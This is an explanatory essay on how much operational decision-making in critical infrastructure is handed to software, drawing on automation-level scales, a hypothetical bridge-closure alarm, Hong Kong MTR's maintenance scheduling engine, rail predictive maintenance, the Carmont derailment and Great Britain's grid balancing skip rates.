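# Delegating operational decisions in critical infrastructure: when machines advise, when they decide, and who answers for the result

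## What an operational decision is and how far it can be handed over

An operational decision is a choice, made while a system is running, that changes what the system does, such as closing a bridge, starting a generator or stopping a train. Staff in power grids, railways, water systems and data centres make these decisions around the clock, and software now has a part in many of them. Some programs only display information, others recommend an action, and a few act on their own. Delegating an operational decision means passing some or all of it to a machine. People disagree about which decisions an owner should delegate, what evidence would justify doing so, and who answers for the result.

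Critical infrastructure means the assets and systems that keep a society's vital functions going. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reports that a 2022 European Union directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. *Keeping critical national infrastructure safe*, an article from BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, counts thirteen sectors on the British list, including civil nuclear and chemical sites. These sectors all use operational technology, meaning the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment such as valves, circuit breakers and signals, as distinct from the office computers that handle bills and email. Control room staff use this technology to watch a whole network and send commands to it. Field engineers go to the equipment itself to inspect it, repair it or operate it by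 hand.

Control rooms vary widely in how much help they get from software. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes staff of Dutch and French grid companies and the Swiss railways, compares three kinds. Grid engineers have few automated aids, so to relieve an overloaded line they rely on experience, live and forecast data, and simulations they set up themselves. Railway dispatchers have more aids, such as the Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System, which follows traffic in real time and offers ways to reroute it. In air traffic control, people carry the final responsibility for safety, and the number of aircraft a controller can watch is the main limit on how many can fly.

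The bridge question is whether and when to move from a system that advises people to one that decides in their place. The phrase is not an established term in engineering or law and has no known author. "Bridge" is a metaphor for the move from advice to decision, though a real bridge is also a good test case.

### An invented bridge and some real ones

In this invented case, a concrete bridge carries a main road over a river. Steel wires under high tension inside the concrete squeeze the deck together so that it can bear traffic. If enough of them snap, the bridge may fail with little visible warning. The owner has fitted acoustic sensors that detect breaking wires, and gauges that measure strain and sag. Software combines the readings into an estimate of the bridge's condition. At 2:50 one winter morning, it reports that the bridge may be unsafe.

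One duty officer is awake in the regional control room and has other roads to watch. The structural engineer on call lives fifty minutes away. Signals and barriers at both ends of the bridge can be operated remotely to close the road, and someone or something must now decide whether to close it. An unnecessary closure would send lorries and ambulances on a long detour, while failing to close the road when necessary could kill people. Who or what should decide depends heavily on how the two mistakes compare in likelihood and harm.

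On a bridge over the railway in the Saxon town of Bad Schandau, acoustic monitoring detects breaks in the tensioned steel and automatically raises an alarm at critical events, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. Traffic restrictions have applied there since 21 October 2025. On the Lueg bridge, which carries the Brenner motorway through Austria, sensors monitor the load-bearing parts day and night, and the operator has added a traffic light to protect drivers if those parts fail, as Stol.it's *Rote Ampel an der Autobahn* reports. With the same roadside hardware, an owner could connect such a light directly to the sensors, letting the system decide when to stop traffic, or to a switch on somebody's desk, leaving that decision to a person.

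Monitoring can also support a decision to reopen a bridge. Bridgeweb's *Cleveland Bridge in Bath, UK* describes an 1826 bridge, used by around 17,000 vehicles a day, where engineers deployed sensors and machine learning so that it could reopen after a closure. There are usually options between fully open and closed. When a defect developed rapidly in Norway's Stavå bridge in April 2021, the road authority closed it, made a temporary repair within days and let traffic back under vehicle restrictions, with people controlling the traffic manually around the clock.

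### Decisions that machines already make

Machines have made some operational decisions on their own for generations. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings pass a preset limit. Together they typically clear a serious fault on a transmission line in about a tenth of a second, before a person could read the alarm.

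Automatic train protection does a similar job on railways. Onboard equipment compares the distance to the point where the train must stop with the distance it needs to stop, which is *v*²/2*a* for a speed *v* and a braking rate *a*. At 160 kilometres an hour, with braking of 0.7 metres per second squared, the train needs about 1,400 metres. Real systems add margins for wet rails and slow brakes. When there is no distance to spare, the equipment overrides the driver and applies the brakes.

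Some of these automatic decisions are large. On 9 August 2019, Great Britain's grid lost several generators within moments of a lightning strike. Its frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell to 48.8, the threshold at which relays cut off about a million customers. People had approved this disconnection years before, when they chose the threshold and which circuits would lose supply first, so the relays acted that afternoon without anyone's approval.

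That earlier approval is possible because the rule is fixed. Engineers can write the condition down, feed a relay the exact current at which it should trip, and watch whether it trips. The same input will give the same output next year. An engineer who disagrees with the rule can point to the number they think is wrong. A fixed rule can still be wrong for some situations. In August 2003, heavy load on the Sammis–Star line in Ohio met a relay's settings for a distant fault, so the relay tripped the line, which helped set off a blackout that reached some 50 million people. But investigators could later identify the setting responsible, and engineers could change it.

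To build a learned system, engineers choose a type of model and a set of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting condition for an alarm may be one that nobody has written down or could write down. An optimiser searches for the action that scores best on an objective people give it, such as the lowest cost or the least total delay, within constraints they also set. The judgement is in the weights, such as how many minutes of delay to a freight train count the same as one minute to a full commuter service. Engineers test both kinds of system by measuring the success rate over a sample of cases, which is weak evidence about a case unlike those in the sample.

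Sharma and Pursiainen base much of their argument on this weakness. They write that AI systems generally cope with uncertainty that past data can represent statistically, but that the most important infrastructure crises cascade from one network to another in ways no one has modelled. Their argument is strong for bridge monitoring, because few bridges collapse while fitted with instruments, so a model will have hardly any collapses to learn from. It is weaker for forecasting the next day's water demand. The type of software also matters. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for control engineers, distinguishes classical machine learning from generative AI, which produces text and other content, and wants "bright-line criteria" to inform American regulators' discussions.

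A common compromise backs up a learned model with a fixed rule. Sharma and Pursiainen note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on AI and functional safety, covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. On the invented bridge, the learned model might estimate the danger from patterns of sound and strain, while a separate switch turns the signals red if the deck sags beyond a fixed number of millimetres. Someone who would never let the model close the road might accept the switch without much argument. But by the time the deck sags, the warning may be very short. The model is there to warn earlier, which calls for more judgement.

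### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of delegation came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. Their table of ten levels was three pages long, but most later authors use a condensed version, roughly as follows.

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
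2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

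The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees, and levels 5 and 6 concern consent. From level 7 upward the machine acts regardless, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Some steps also matter much more than others. Moving from level 3 to level 4 shortens the list on a control room screen, while moving from level 5 to level 6 lets the machine act when the person says nothing.

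Some real tools don't fit the scale well. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room, presents a range of options with the evidence for and against each. It belongs around level 2 or 3 if judged by the number of options it offers. But its designers aimed to keep engineers from relying on it too much or too little, which the scale doesn't measure.

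A larger problem is that one number cannot describe how automated a system is when it does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree. Sheridan had also helped to write the original scale, which this model revised.

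The four functions suit bridges well. Cappello et al. (2016) describe the usual approach to monitoring a structure as a chain: sensors are installed on the bridge, the data are analysed, an algorithm recognises and locates possible damage, and the responsible manager makes the decision. The sensors do the gathering, the next two steps are analysis, and the manager does the choosing. Lowering the barriers would be the fourth function. In this arrangement a machine does almost all of the gathering and analysis but none of the choosing, so it would be rated, misleadingly, as level 1 on the ten-level scale. Cappello et al. add that it is not fully clear how the manager is supposed to get from the data to a decision, which is one reason for wanting software to recommend one.

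The four functions also show that owners can delegate a decision without noticing. Suppose the bridge software only informs. It still raises no alarm below a certain threshold, so on every quiet night the bridge stays open without anyone having looked at the strain readings and judged them acceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Control Principle*, a page from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, one commentator takes responsibility to mean that every decision is "either made by a person or specifically delegated to the machine". If an installer left the alarm threshold at its factory value, the decision was delegated, but hardly specifically. The same commentator expects the principle to become especially hard to apply as AI systems behave in more flexible and open-ended ways.

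### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators speak more often of loops than of levels. The loop is the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting used to control a system. When a person is *in the loop*, the action does not happen without them. A person *on the loop* watches the machine run the cycle and can step in. When the person is *out of the loop*, the cycle runs without routine human involvement.

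"Out of the loop" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. In human-factors research it describes an operator who has lost track of the system after automation took over the work, and who performs badly when he or she has to take it back. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) uses this meaning and treats intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved enough to avoid the problem. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter on research needs, had already described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A duty officer who must approve every closure is in the loop in the only sense an organisation chart will record, but is out of it in the older sense if the software has been right for three years and the officer no longer knows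 what normal strain looks like.

Sharma and Pursiainen apply the loop vocabulary to infrastructure and add a fourth mode, in which people are *in command*. The table lists their four modes, the uses they propose for each, and the closest setting on the bridge alarm.

| Oversight mode | The person's part | Proposed use | Closest setting for the bridge alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (out of the loop) | None in routine running; safety limits and a fallback exist beforehand | Routine operation, and stabilising equipment within milliseconds | Direct control |
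| On the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance and steady running | Veto, or direct control with notice |
| In the loop | Must approve before the system proceeds | Restoring or reconfiguring service, and other high-consequence decisions | Approval |
| In command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | None; it concerns who sets the machine's limits |

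Sharma and Pursiainen call the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" the crucial one, because human approval is part of the decision only when a person is in the loop. That seems right, but "on the loop" is a loose term. It covers a supervisor who gets five minutes' notice and can prevent a road closure, and also one who learns of the closure after it happens and can only reverse it. Whether the supervisor can prevent an action or only reverse it matters little when a train brakes, but considerably when a generator trips and needs hours to restart.

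The command mode belongs to a different dimension from the other three. People who set the operating limits within which a machine may act are in command whether the system is fully automated or advisory. Sharma and Pursiainen accept something close to this when they say that the modes are complementary and that one system may run several at once or switch between them.

They drew their criteria for choosing a mode from standards, regulation and earlier research, and did not test the modes against each other in a working control room. The criteria agree for many decisions but conflict in the case of the bridge. For transport, they propose that a person approve high-consequence decisions, and closing a main road at night is one, because it has serious consequences and interrupts a service. But they also propose full automation where people are physically too slow to act, and a deck that has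 begun to fail may leave too little time for a telephone call. Which criterion should prevail depends on how much warning the sensors give and how often they are wrong, and a table of modes doesn't include either figure.

### The bridge alarm under five settings

Suppose the owner can configure the alarm in five ways. The sensors, software and barriers are the same in all five, and so is the estimate at ten to three that the bridge may be unsafe.

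| Setting | What the software does | What the duty officer can do | If nobody answers | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Reports wire breaks and rising strain | Work out a response and carry it out | Bridge stays open | 1 |
| Recommendation | Also proposes closing the bridge | Close it, do something else or do nothing | Bridge stays open | 4 |
| Approval | Prepares the closure and waits for a yes | Say yes or no | Bridge stays open | 5 |
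| Veto | Announces a closure in five minutes | Say no in time | Bridge closes | 6 |
| Direct control | Closes the bridge and reports that it has done so | Reopen it | Bridge has already closed | 7 or higher |

If the system provides only information, the duty officer might see a count of wire breaks in the past hour and a rising line on a graph. Few duty officers are structural engineers, so this one will probably phone the engineer on call, while traffic keeps crossing the bridge.

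A recommendation uses the data to propose an action. It has no effect by itself: the officer still has to lower the barriers, and may override the software by imposing a weight limit or waiting for the engineer. *Engineering intelligence*, an account by the British infrastructure contractor Amey of its own approach, would stop delegation at about this level or the next. Amey writes that a model may flag that a bridge needs attention, but only an experienced engineer can interpret the finding and approve a proportionate response. Amey supplies such engineers, so it may have an interest in that conclusion. Its example is also a maintenance job, where an engineer may have days to think. The argument is harder to defend when a decision is needed in the middle of the night and the engineer is fifty minutes away.

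Under approval, the software prepares the closure and the officer starts it with one word. This is faster than acting on a recommendation, but saying yes takes so little effort that the officer may stop examining the question. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or lack of output over other evidence, can occur in any of the five settings, but approval makes it very easy.

Under a veto, the software announces that the bridge will close at five to three and closes it unless the officer objects. Under approval, it closes the bridge only if the officer says yes. The screen shows the same two buttons under both rules, and the same person has the authority to press either. A clear yes or no also has the same effect under both, so the rules differ only when no reply arrives in time. The bridge then stays open under approval but closes under a veto.

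The choice between an approval rule and a veto rule matters mainly when the officer does not reply promptly, and control rooms cannot count on a prompt reply. The officer may be dealing with a crash on another road or with several alarms at once. The storm that is straining the bridge may have cut the data link. The officer may also be at the desk, looking at the message, and unable to decide. In each case, traffic keeps moving if the system needs approval to stop it, and stops if the system can act unless vetoed. Whoever configured the system made that choice, perhaps years earlier.

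"A human makes the final decision" is therefore an incomplete description of either arrangement. The description also has to include what the system does if nobody answers and how long it waits. A ten-second veto period gives the officer no time to check anything, so it amounts to direct control by the system. An hour would let the engineer reach the bridge, but traffic would keep crossing during that hour on a structure that the software has flagged as possibly unsafe. If the system must wait for approval with no time limit, traffic could keep crossing indefinitely.

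Under direct control, the machine lowers the barriers before the officer hears about it. The officer can still override it, but that now means reopening a bridge that a machine has just closed as unsafe. This takes more nerve than declining to close it, and most people would surely wait for the engineer. The machine's decision therefore tends to stand beyond the first few minutes, even where the officer has full formal power to reverse it.

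The best setting may be different for closing the bridge and for reopening it. If the software later judges the bridge sound and proposes to reopen it, a veto would let traffic back onto a doubtful structure if nobody replied. An owner could reasonably choose a veto for closing and approval for reopening. An owner could also hand over the lesser actions first, letting the software hold traffic at a red light for ten minutes by itself but having it ask a person about anything longer. Calling out the engineer is another lesser action, since a false alarm means a lost night's sleep and the call commits nobody to closing the road. It is still an operational decision, because it determines where a skilled person should go next and how soon.

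## Engineers carrying out work that software has scheduled

In *direction of work*, a kind of delegation that the five alarm settings leave out, software decides which jobs get done, when and by whom, and people do them. An operator who receives a recommendation can weigh it against other actions and may override it, but a technician who receives a work order for 2 a.m. at a particular junction usually sees only that order, not the jobs it displaced. Of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated, software does much of the decision selection and people carry out all of the actions.

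### Hong Kong's night window

MTR Corporation, which runs Hong Kong's railways, has used software to schedule engineering work since 2004. Most public information about the system comes from Andy Chun, the City University of Hong Kong computer scientist whose team built it, and from MTR managers.

Passenger trains leave little time for repairs. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for a Computerized Maintenance Scheduling System* (Lai and Chun) gives the available hours as 1:30 to 5:30 a.m. According to *Engineering Works Scheduling for Hong Kong's Rail Network* (Chun and Suen, 2014), MTR had to fit more than 2,600 jobs a week into that gap, involving over 10,000 maintenance staff. Over 200 of the jobs needed a "possession", meaning exclusive use of a stretch of track. A more recent newspaper report, am730's *港鐵引新工程車及換軌枕機 換短軌省三成人手*, gives an average of about 200 jobs a night, done in what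 staff call the "golden two hours". That is about 1,400 a week, so MTR may now count jobs differently.

Before 2004, planners from several departments met each week with a printout of requests for engineering work and allocated them one at a time, keeping some 60 to 70 rules in mind. *Scheduling Engineering Works for the MTR Corporation in Hong Kong* (Chun, Yeung and colleagues, 2005) gives examples of these rules. Nobody may work on foot within 600 metres of a possession where the traction power is on. A train with a battery locomotive at each end can have at most three wagons. Other rules cover the skills of supervisors and the depots where engineering trains must start and finish.

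The developers wrote each rule as a condition, a check and a message to display if the check fails. Much of the content came from MTR's rulebook, but some of it existed only as staff experience, and people had to settle "grey areas" before anyone could code them. Slashdot's *The AI Boss That Deploys Hong Kong's Subway Engineers* (2014) gives a later total of 200 rules, including limits on night-time noise near homes. These are fixed rules that engineers can read and dispute, and nothing in the published design learns rules from data.

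### How the software builds a week's work

The software, which its designers call the AI Engine, first checks each request as a team types it in. Suppose a team asks to walk a tunnel on Tuesday, 400 metres from a possession with the power on. The request fails the 600-metre rule, the screen shows why, and the team can try Wednesday. Under the old system, the team might have waited a week to find out.

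The engine then drafts the weekly schedule as a constraint-satisfaction problem. Each of the variables *v*₁ to *v*ₙ takes a value from its own finite set, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. Each rule permits a subset of the combinations in *d*₁ × … × *d*ₙ, called a constraint, and a valid schedule is a combination that satisfies every constraint. For each request, one variable records whether to grant it and another whether to combine it with a nearby job. If a crew needs any two nights out of five, two more variables take nights as their values.

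Even if each of 200 possession requests could only be approved or rejected, there would be 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, too many for any computer to try. The engine therefore uses the planners' shortcut of taking the highest-priority jobs first and, among those, the earliest requests. It then combines neighbouring jobs that can share a locomotive or a supervisor, and makes a second pass to schedule more work with the resources this frees.

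The first design instead used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate schedules, scores each with a "fitness" formula, and mixes and alters the best ones over many rounds. Chun and colleagues report that this produced optimised schedules, but that planners struggled to see why one was better than another because the only explanation was a difference in scores. The team therefore used the planners' shortcut to schedule the high-priority jobs and the genetic algorithm to fit in the rest. Chun and Suen mention only the rule-guided search in their description of the 2013 replacement. The engine also lists the rule or missing resource behind each refusal, so a department that is turned down can challenge the specific reason.

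MTR fixes the schedule three weeks ahead, so changes are inevitable. When an urgent repair comes in, the engine uses a third method, iterative repair, to check whether the job fits without disturbing anything else. If it doesn't, the engine searches for other jobs to combine it with. In the 2004 version this took seconds to tens of seconds, and a planner approved any resulting changes.

Planners also kept other powers. Managers received the draft a day before the weekly meeting, settled small conflicts among themselves, and used the meeting to review and approve the result. The engine's draft was a proposal to the managers, but the crews, who were not at the meeting, received the approved schedule as an instruction. The same software can therefore advise one group and direct another, so calling it "advisory" or "automated" is incomplete without saying for whom.

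Press coverage in 2014 called the engine an "AI boss". In Slashdot's *Interviews*, Chun replied that engineers "have total say on how best to get their job done" and that the system kept no record of their performance. Crews can therefore choose their method, but the engine has already set where and when they work.

### What it saved, and what runs now

The published benefits are substantial, but the people who built or bought the system reported all of them. Lai and Suen each served as chief information officer at MTR.

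| Measure | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of planning possessions | At least 51% better (an estimate) | Lai and Chun |
| Booked access on foot where nobody turned up | About 30% before, 4.1% in February 2005 | Lai and Chun |
| Access on foot without a booking | About 50% before, 6.4% in February 2005 | Lai and Chun |
| Time for a controller to grant access to the track | 75 seconds before, 33 after | Lai and Chun |
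| Time spent dispatching crews each night | More than 30 minutes saved | Chun and Suen |
| Value of the productivity gain | Over US$1 million a year | Chun and Suen |

METRO Magazine's *Hong Kong rail uses artificial intelligence to deploy engineers* (2014), relaying a *New Scientist* report, gives a lower figure, $800,000 a year, for the extra half hour of work each night. Several of these gains may owe little to AI. MTR introduced a computerised booking system in 2002 and added the AI engine two years later, and the before-and-after figures cover the booking system as a whole. People may turn up more often simply because they booked their slots online and a controller can see the bookings on a screen.

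Chun and colleagues compared the engine's schedules with 21 weeks of human ones and found 5 to 10 violations of hard rules per day in the human schedules and none in the engine's. Some of the violations were typing errors, and staff had corrected the real ones before any work began, so the comparison shows that the engine catches mistakes earlier, but not that it prevented accidents. The engine's schedules were also almost certain to have no violations, because it rejects any schedule that breaks a rule on its list. That list can be incomplete. Before the 2013 launch, MTR and the university tested the new version on months of real operating data, then filled the gaps they found in the rules.

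It is unclear whether the same engine still schedules overnight work on Hong Kong's railway. City University of Hong Kong's *MTR*, the developer's project page, says the engine has been in daily use on all lines since July 2013, but the page is undated. MTR Corporation's *K4267* (2025) invites bids for an "AI Train Route Planning System" to decide where passenger and engineering trains on the East Rail Line should stand overnight, due for completion in the last quarter of 2026. The 2013 engine already assigned overnight positions to passenger trains, so MTR Corporation may be extending that function or replacing it.

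### When a prediction sends the crew

In Hong Kong's system, people decide which jobs are needed, and software schedules them. Predictive maintenance can automate that decision too. A model estimates which equipment is about to fail, and a crew goes to it.

SMRT, a Singapore rail operator with only three hours a night for track repairs, announced a fault-prediction platform called Jarvis in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *SMRT taps AI and analytics to predict rail faults* (2026) describes machine learning applied to more than 30 years of operating and failure records, which staff can search through a chatbot. SMRT's chief executive, Ngien Hoon Ping, said the platform can identify which point machine, the device that moves the rails at a junction, is "acting up", so that technicians go straight to it the same night. More than 50 engineers are taking part in the first phase. The platform is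 advising if a supervisor still chooses which suspect machines to visit, but it is directing work once its alerts go straight onto a technician's list.

MTR is moving the same way. Its tunnel drones completed trials on the East Rail Line in late 2025, and The Standard's *MTR bags three ICT awards for AI and drone railway innovations* (2026) reports that maintenance teams can use AI analysis of the drones' recordings to target their work. In spring 2026, MTR was still planning a model to predict wheel wear, according to The Standard's *MTR to launch integrated wheelset maintenance centre, doubling capacity*.

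None of these reports gives a hit rate or a count of false call-outs, so it is hard to judge whether the predictions justify sending a crew out at night. When faults are rare, even an accurate model can send crews mostly to healthy machines. Suppose 10 of a railway's 2,000 point machines develop a fault in a given week. A model that finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy machines will send crews to 8 faulty machines and about 20 healthy ones. About seven in ten call-outs would then find nothing, although the model classifies about 99% of the machines correctly.

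When engineers have only a short time to work overnight, an unnecessary visit wastes some of that time as well as wages. After a cracked rail disrupted trains in April 2024, an MTR director said more frequent checks would be difficult because other works also needed the overnight hours, the South China Morning Post reported. A false call-out can therefore displace a routine inspection that would have found a fault.

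Operators may also struggle to count false call-outs. If a technician cleans and adjusts a machine that the model flagged, and it then runs for a year without failing, the model may have been right or the machine may never have been at risk. A crew can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the machine's condition before touching it. An owner could also ignore a sample of low-risk alerts and see what fails, though few would try that with equipment whose failure could derail a train.

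### What the person on site can still decide

Suppose a bridge owner uses software to schedule inspections, and it books an engineer to check one strain gauge under the deck between one and three in the morning. The booking breaks no rule, because the engineer is qualified for the job, the access platform is free and a lane closure is in place. But the platform is icy. The engineer should be able to refuse the job, and the software can't evaluate the refusal because it has no information about the ice.

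Two events on MTR's East Rail Line in 2025 show how overnight engineering work can depart from its schedule. On 5 February a crane wagon on an engineering train tilted because of a faulty levelling system, and staff needed nearly eight hours to clear it (The Standard, *MTR faces scrutiny after eight hour disruption on East Rail Line*). On 27 April a lifting platform on another engineering train would not come down. It was close to the overhead cables, so staff had to take precautions before moving the train (Hong Kong government notice, *Engineering train fault probed*, 2025). Scheduling software can reserve the crane, the crew and the track for the same hour, but it cannot predict that the crane will fail. Staff on site had to decide what was safe while the morning service was delayed.

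Planned separation between trains and maintenance crews can also fail. In 2020, before the day's service began on Hong Kong's West Rail Line, a maintenance crew's last protection was an MTR driver who saw them and stopped the train 100 metres away. Mok reports in *Hong Kong rail operator MTR Corporation to investigate near miss* that MTR suspended a traffic controller and said it could not rule out human error.

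A crew's right to refuse a job may be weak in practice. MTR never had enough slots for all the requests, so a crew that refused could lose its slot and perhaps wait weeks for another. A contractor might also lose the fee. An owner who wants honest refusals could keep a few slots free for rebooking and pay for the visit whether or not the crew does the work.

Engineers also need a way to report that the model is wrong. If they can only close a work order by marking it "completed", an engineer who finds nothing wrong with the machine still records a success. A system that learns from these records may then treat the false alarm as correct and produce more like it. The form needs at least a "no fault found" option, and somebody has to read those entries.

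Engineers should be able to do more than the ticket asks, within limits. An engineer who comes to check a gauge and notices rusty water running from a joint ought to look further, even if the next job starts late. But a railway crew that leaves its possession (the section of track closed for its work) to look at something may come within 600 metres of live equipment that the scheduler had kept away from it. It is safer to let crews investigate freely inside their possession and give them a quick way to request more track or time. The scheduler's repair function could answer such a request within a minute if a controller is free to approve it.

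### The job that nobody scheduled

Someone has to be there to use any of these powers. On 13 November 2022, a train on MTR's Tsuen Wan Line hit a metal barrier that had leaned towards the track. The collision tore several doors off a carriage, and about 150 passengers walked through the tunnel to the next station, according to RTHK's *Displaced barrier behind train derailment corroded* (2023). Severe corrosion had broken the barrier's bolts. MTR added specific maintenance for such barriers after the accident, according to *Govt receives detailed train report* (2023). *Hong Kong's exposed MTR flaws in urgent need of fix*, a South China Morning Post editorial, concluded that MTR had apparently not monitored their corrosion regularly before.

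No investigator blamed the scheduling engine, and it may have worked perfectly. It arranges the requests that people submit and checks them against one another and against the rules. If nobody requests an inspection of the barrier bolts, the engine has no conflict to detect and no refusal to explain. The developers' claim that the engine ensures safety therefore applies only to jobs that someone has requested.

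A worse case, in Scotland, involved an ordinary maintenance database and no AI. On 12 August 2020 a passenger train derailed at Carmont after striking debris, killing three people and injuring the other six on board, as Railway Gazette's *Accident site at Carmont* reports. RAIB (2022), the official report by Britain's rail accident investigators, traced the debris to a gravel-filled drain, built in 2011 and 2012, and the ground around it. When the drain was finished, nobody entered it in Ellipse, the system that the track's owner, Network Rail, uses for inspections and maintenance. RailStaff reports that investigators sampled 11 drainage projects and found that five had never been entered in the asset management system.

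By 2020 the database listed the lower part of the drain but not the upper part. On 13 May, three months before the accident, two Network Rail staff inspected drains in the area with a hand-held computer loaded with that list, and Railnews (2021) reports that they relied on it. They were nearby and might have raised a concern, but their screen showed no reason to walk further up the slope. The Press and Journal quotes the investigators as finding no evidence that anyone had inspected the upper part since its construction. An inspection might not have prevented the derailment, because the contractor had also failed to build the drain as designed.

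Predictive maintenance could make such omissions more common if owners use it to replace routine visits. A model raises no alarm about a drain that has no sensor or record, so on a screen that drain looks the same as one in good condition. Routine visits can also miss defects. In an earlier case of a cracked rail in Hong Kong, EMSD, the government department that oversees railway safety there, found that MTR had looked at the rail every three days and tested it with ultrasound every two weeks, in line with international practice. Engineers can improve an inspection method that missed a defect, but at Carmont there had been no inspection.

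Owners can estimate how much a model misses by sending crews to inspect a random sample of the equipment it has not flagged. If they inspect 300 such items and find no defects, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged items are defective, since a 1% defect rate would produce a defect-free sample of that size only about one time in twenty. This takes crew time on sound equipment, and a sample drawn from the register cannot include equipment that the register omits, such as the upper drain at Carmont.

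To find unlisted equipment, engineers have to survey the site or go through construction records, and check whether each item has an entry in the maintenance system. After the barrier accident, MTR surveyed trackside structures and equipment across its network. After Carmont, the investigators recommended that Network Rail check whether everything built in Scotland since 2012 that needed routine inspection was in its maintenance systems, then extend the search to older works and the rest of Britain where the risk justified it. The British rail regulator was still dealing with that recommendation almost five years after the derailment (ORR, 2025).

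## Engineers accepting or overriding a recommendation

A person who receives a recommendation from software *accepts* it by carrying it out or approving it, and *overrides* it by deciding to do something else or nothing. An override is *justified* if it was reasonable given what the person knew or could have found out in the time available.

The outcome alone can't settle whether an override was justified. Suppose the software recommends closing a bridge, and the duty officer keeps it open after confirming that a contractor is drilling beside the acoustic sensors and that strain and sag are normal. That override is justified even if an unrelated defect brings down the deck a month later. If the officer had instead kept the bridge open to avoid the paperwork, the override would be unjustified, even if the bridge stood for decades.

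Some responses are hard to classify as accepting or overriding a recommendation. An engineer may start a recommended generator ten minutes late, or run it at 30 megawatts when the software recommended 50. Whoever compiles an acceptance rate has to decide how to count these responses, and two control rooms that count them differently can't compare their rates.

A high acceptance rate does not show that the advice is good or that anyone checked it. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad, and three engineers with different habits each respond to all of them.

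| Engineer's habit | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Checks carefully, with a few mistakes | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The careful engineer and the one who overrides at random have the same acceptance rate, although the careful engineer stops eight bad actions and the other stops one. The engineer who checks nothing has the highest rate. Acceptance can also be high because the cases are easy, or because developers trained the software to imitate what engineers already do. Sometimes the engineers had already made the same decision before seeing the recommendation, so the software changed nothing. The rate is not very informative unless someone separately judges whether each recommendation was good.

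### How Great Britain's control room balances supply and demand

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity control room, publishes estimates of how often its engineers pass over a cheaper option, which allows a partial check of this kind. Power companies trade electricity in advance and tell NESO what they expect to produce or use. These plans never match demand exactly, so NESO's engineers correct the difference in real time to keep the frequency close to 50 hertz.

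They do much of this through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which companies quote prices for changing the plans of their power stations, batteries and other units. An offer is a price for producing more or consuming less, and a bid is a price for the reverse. When an engineer accepts one of these prices, the instruction is called a "bid offer acceptance". "Acceptance" here means accepting a company's price, whether or not the software recommended it.

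In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. Engineers could not find the cheapest combination by hand at that pace. An older system called SORT gives them zone-by-zone recommendations on which units to instruct, known as dispatch advice. The newer Open Balancing Platform calculates an optimised set of instructions for batteries and small units and, according to NESO's *Skip rates*, can send hundreds of instructions with one command.

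NESO introduced the platform in December 2023. In the first quarter of 2025, batteries received more than 14 times as many instructions a day as in the last quarter of 2023, and the volume instructed was about five times as large. NESO expects the platform to replace its existing systems by 2027.

Engineers still have to judge how much power the system needs, what to hold in reserve and whether using a cheap unit would overload a line. When an engineer sends hundreds of instructions with one command, they can check the total and look for anything odd, but can hardly assess each battery separately. A log might then contain hundreds of acceptances from a single review.

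### What a skip is

A skip occurs when the control room instructs a more expensive unit although a cheaper one was available. NESO measures skips by the energy involved, in five-minute periods. Its headline skip rate is the cheaper energy that engineers passed over, divided by the total energy they needed for balancing.

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a set of slides for the industry, gives a worked example of the skip rate. Eleven 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) blocks of energy are available, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. The control room needs 5 MWh, which blocks 1 to 5 would supply most cheaply, but the engineers take blocks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. They skipped blocks 3 and 4, so the skip rate is 2/5, or 40%.

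Block 3, however, belongs to a unit that is providing frequency response, adjusting its output automatically when the frequency moves. Using that block for ordinary balancing could leave less protection against a sudden fault. The engineers also took one of the more expensive blocks so that another unit could provide frequency response. If analysts exclude both blocks, the requirement falls to 4 MWh, which blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5 would meet most cheaply. Only block 4 now counts as skipped, so the skip rate is 1/4, or 25%, even though the engineers' decisions are the same in both calculations.

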